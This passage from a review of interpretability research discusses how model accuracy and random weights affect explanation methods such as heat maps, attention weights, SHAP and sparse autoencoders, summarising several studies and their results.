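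They then asked how much of the hyperparameters' influence on the heat maps passes through the prediction. A heat map explains the score for one class, usually the class that the network predicted. The team shuffled the predictions, so that the methods often had to explain a different class, and calculated the correlation again. Roughly,

influence through the prediction = correlation before shuffling − correlation after shuffling

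In an invented example, a method's correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.4, while the reference falls from 1 to 0.2. These drops measure the influence through the prediction, which is 0.1 for the method and 0.8 for the reference, a shortfall of 0.7. In the real networks, the shortfall grew as accuracy rose. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the hyperparameters' influence on the heat map did not pass through the prediction.

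Both results can be true because a method's overall correlation can rise while the part that passes through the prediction falls further behind the reference. Karimi and colleagues find the second result concerning because accurate networks are the ones people are likely to deploy.

Heat maps may still describe accurate networks just as faithfully. Accurate networks mostly give the same answers, but they may reach them in different ways, and correct explanations would then differ even where the predictions don't. Measured against the reference, the method would look worse because of those differences. The predictions of accurate networks also vary little, which makes correlations with them harder to interpret. At most, the study shows that hyperparameters affect heat maps in ways that the predictions don't reveal, even when the networks perform well.

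### Attention in networks chosen for accuracy

In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) studied networks that had done well in a hyperparameter search. The networks classified sets of 250 items. In the simplest task, a set was positive if it contained at least one item of type A. In another, it had to contain both A and B, and in a third, exactly one of the two types. The items were lists of four random numbers, images of digits, or protein measurements from single breast-tumour cells.

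Each network gives every item an attention weight and makes its prediction from the weighted average. Haab and colleagues knew which items determined the correct label, so they could check whether those items received the highest weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item has a higher weight than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. A network that assigned weights at random would score 0.5.

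For each task, the five configurations with the best validation accuracy were each trained with 100 random seeds. A network counted as a failure if it scored 0.65 or less, and a configuration counted as bad if at least 10% of its networks failed.

| Items | Positive if the set contains | Mean attention score | Bad configurations | Networks that failed | Correlation between accuracy and attention score |
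|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | A | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 5.3% | 0 |
| Random numbers | A and B | 0.59 | 5 of 5 | 69.3% | 0.50 |
| Random numbers | A or B, not both | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 42.3% | 0.65 |
| Digits | A | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | 1.3% | −0.03 |
| Digits | A and B | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | 12.3% | −0.01 |
| Digits | A or B, not both | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 11.3% | 0.12 |
| Tumour cells | A | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | 6.0% | 0 |
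| Tumour cells | A and B | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 10.0% | 0.07 |
| Tumour cells | A or B, not both | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 10.7% | 0.04 |

Of the 45 configurations, 22 were bad, although all came from the top of a search. Choosing the most accurate runs would not have solved the problem. In the simplest task with random numbers, every network had perfect validation accuracy, but some still had poor attention scores. For one configuration of the digits task with "A or B, not both", attention scores among the most accurate tenth of runs differed by as much as 0.83.

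The two high correlations in the table are the best evidence here that accuracy matters. In those tasks, runs with lower accuracy tended to have worse attention. But Haab and colleagues compared good networks with slightly less good ones. They didn't run the same test on the configurations that did badly in the search, and failures might be more common among those.

A low score also doesn't prove that attention weights misrepresent how the network works. In the simplest task, about half the items in a positive set are relevant, and one would be enough to determine the label. A network could give nearly equal weight to all the items and still detect the relevant ones in the average. Its attention weights would accurately reflect how it combines the items but would be a poor guide to which ones are relevant.

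Averaging the attention weights of 20 networks from several configurations eliminated failures in seven of the nine tasks. In the task with the most failures, averaging lowered the failure rate from 69.3% to 32.0% when the networks shared a single configuration, and to 15.3% when they came from several. Averaging can help researchers learn which items matter in the data, but it doesn't help them understand one particular network.

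### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights is an extreme case of a weak model. Researchers mainly use such networks as controls. If a method gives similar output for a trained network and a random one, the output can't be good evidence of what training added.

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, who later ran the debugging tests with faulty image models. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the experiment's two checks. One replaced trained weights with random ones, much like the later lost-weights test. The other trained a network on data with random labels, so that it couldn't learn the real task. Only two of the methods fully passed. The others produced heat maps that looked much the same as those from the normally trained network, and the map for a handwritten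 zero might still trace the zero's outline. For some methods, numerical comparisons detected differences that people couldn't see.

A simple formula shows how this can happen. One common method multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient:

attribution of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

If black pixels have the value zero, their attribution is zero whatever the network's weights are. Only the bright pixels of the digit can appear in the heat map, so the heat map will roughly trace the digit for any network. The attributions within the digit depend on the weights, but a reader may not notice how they differ between networks.

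Yona and Greenfeld made the related point, in a 2021 reply that Chaszczewicz also summarises, that a failed check doesn't prove that a method generally ignores the weights. The network's design alone may produce plausible maps for some combinations of method and task, so the same method could pass on a different task.

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) extends these checks to text. The researchers trained BERT and three similar models on four data sets to judge the sentiment of financial headlines and film reviews, and to identify people's professions from their biographies. For each of the 16 combinations of model and data set, they compared the trained network with a second one whose final layers started training from different random weights, and with an "untrained" network whose final layers were still random.

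The first of two tests listed the quarter of the words with the highest attributions in each network, then divided the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. For one film review, each list had six words and two were the same, an overlap of 2/10, or 20%. Two random selections would overlap by about 14% in a long text. The second test removed words in order of attribution until the prediction changed. A good method should rank the important words first, so its order should require fewer removals than a random one.

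The table gives the average overlap for all 16 cases, except that the averages for word removal leave out one case in which the untrained network always gave the same answer.

| Method | Overlap, two trained networks | Overlap, trained and untrained | Words removed, trained | Words removed, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% | 48% | 34% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% | 46% | 34% |
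| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% | 43% | 35% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% | 27% | 23% |
| Random order | – | – | 63% | 43% |

Two trained networks agreed on 88% to 98% of their predictions, but SHAP was the only method that clearly gave them much more similar attributions than it gave a trained and an untrained network. With the plain gradient, the overlap was about the same whether or not the second network had been trained.

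The untrained networks were only partly untrained, however, because they kept the trained network's encoder, the large part that processes the text. One BERT version correctly classified only 21% of sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Reversing its answers would have made it right 79% of the time, so it was still distinguishing the two kinds of sentence. Some similarity between its attributions and the trained network's is therefore to be expected.

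Every method beat a random order on both trained and untrained networks, though by a smaller margin on the untrained ones. The researchers also count the result on untrained networks as a failure, but even a random network depends on some words more than others, and a method that finds them is working correctly. This test compares the method with the network itself, so it is better evidence of reliability than the overlap is. SHAP needed 43% as many removals as a random order on trained networks and 54% on untrained ones. For Integrated Gradients, the figures were 69% and 82%, while the other two methods changed by only a few points. This comparison is rough because the predictions of untrained networks were easier to change.

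### Random language models with convincing features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations x as a sum of a few directions dⱼ from a long list:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ, where most of the zⱼ are zero

Researchers hope each direction, or feature, stands for one concept. To check this, they have a language model describe the texts in which a feature is active. A language model then uses the description to predict which words activate the feature. The more often these predictions are right, the more interpretable researchers consider the feature.

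Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. The features of the random and trained versions had similar interpretability scores, especially in the larger models. Scores were near chance only in a control where each word had a different random embedding each time it appeared.

Features in a random model can get high scores without the model understanding language, because it receives the same words as a trained model and can pass on some of the patterns in them. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The entropy is zero if a feature is active on only one word, and log₂ 4, or 2 bits, if it is equally active on four. It increased in the later layers of trained models, which suggests more abstract features,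 but stayed low in random models, where many features seem to have responded to only one or a few words. A description of such a feature, like "the word 'river'", can be completely accurate and easy to test, so it gets a high score.

Earlier results were more reassuring. Heap and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers. A 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models, which fits the one-layer result. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, unlike particular words, aren't necessarily rare. They claim that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders find something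 extra in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing extra.

Later work found that the scores can be misleading for well-trained models too, a problem that better tuning of the subject model wouldn't solve. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language models intact and restricted parts of the autoencoder to random or nearly random values. The restricted version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal one, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 in a test of whether editing features has the intended effect on the model. The team also tried autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions of the data, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they accounted for 71% of the variance.

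Some instability also comes from the autoencoder's own training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes autoencoders trained with different random seeds on the same layer of GPT-2. As the autoencoders' training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that failed to reappear across seeds fell at first, then levelled off above zero. Differences between subject models can't explain this instability, since all the autoencoders were trained on the same one.

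### Planted evidence that a network doesn't use

A weak subject model can spoil even tests with a known answer, which ought to avoid these problems. A common test uses graph neural networks, which process data made of points and links, such as atoms and chemical bonds. Researchers generate random graphs and plant a small shape in some of them, often a "house" (a square with a triangle on top). They then train a network to recognise which graphs or points belong to a class defined by the shape. An explanation method passes if it identifies the planted shape.

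Chaszczewicz summarises several objections from a 2021 paper by Faber and colleagues. One is that a poorly trained network may not use the planted shape. A correct explanation would then identify something else, and the test would count it as wrong. Suppose a network uses the house in 60 of 100 graphs and counts links in the other 40. A perfect method would identify the house in only those 60 graphs and score 60%. It would rank below a method that scores 100% by searching for houses without examining the network.

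There is a good case for tuning the subject model for this purpose, as there was in the tests with a known formula, where Murdoch and colleagues asked for near-perfect accuracy. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model uses the features a researcher expects. Faber and colleagues also describe a network that has to tell graphs with shape A from graphs with shape B. It could look only for B and answer "A" whenever it doesn't find it. It would always be right without using shape A, and an explanation that pointed to A would be false.

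A network may also need only part of the shape. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that for several types of point, the square or the triangle alone predicts the class almost as well as the whole house. A network that uses only the triangle could therefore be very accurate, and a method that correctly identified the triangle would score lower for leaving out the rest. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, similarly cautions that it isn't always clear whether a model used the supposed ground truth.

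Faber and colleagues built three new data sets to avoid such problems, and no method did well on all of them. When a network is well trained and has to use the planted evidence, a failure is much more likely to come from the method.

### Why the experiments disagree

These experiments seem to disagree largely because they judge explanations by different standards. Liu and Udell reward rankings that stay the same when the training sample changes, which favours accurate models that learn similar things from each sample. Karimi and colleagues reward heat maps that change only when the prediction does, which counts against accurate networks that reach the same answers in different ways. Haab and colleagues reward attention to the items that determine the label, whether or not the network needs to single them out. A method could describe every network perfectly and still get different results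 on the three measures.

The word-removal test depends less on such assumptions, and its results suggest that interpretation methods lose some of their advantage on very poor networks but remain useful. One problem with the test is that a text with missing words is unlike anything the network saw in training. Another is that it compares trained networks with ones whose final layers are random. An untuned network usually lies between these extremes, so results from them don't establish how well the methods work on it.

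The reliability of interpretation methods may depend on a model's accuracy only up to a threshold, as in the competence test for subject models. Above that threshold, the choice of method and the random seed may matter much more. This would fit the similar results for mid-accuracy and top CIFAR-10 networks and the weak correlations in seven of Haab and colleagues' nine tasks. But none of the experiments tested for such a threshold, and it would probably differ between tasks.

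None of the experiments used textual entailment or NER either. The closest are the text classifiers for sentiment and professions, whose networks were either well tuned or had random final layers. The experiments also tested feature rankings, heat maps, attention and sparse autoencoders, while the pathways study relied on principal components and linear probes. Its probes for capital letters scored 0.98 on both NER models. A random network might score nearly as high, because its character encoder may respond differently to capital and lowercase letters even without training. If so, the 0.98 score would show little about the effect of training.
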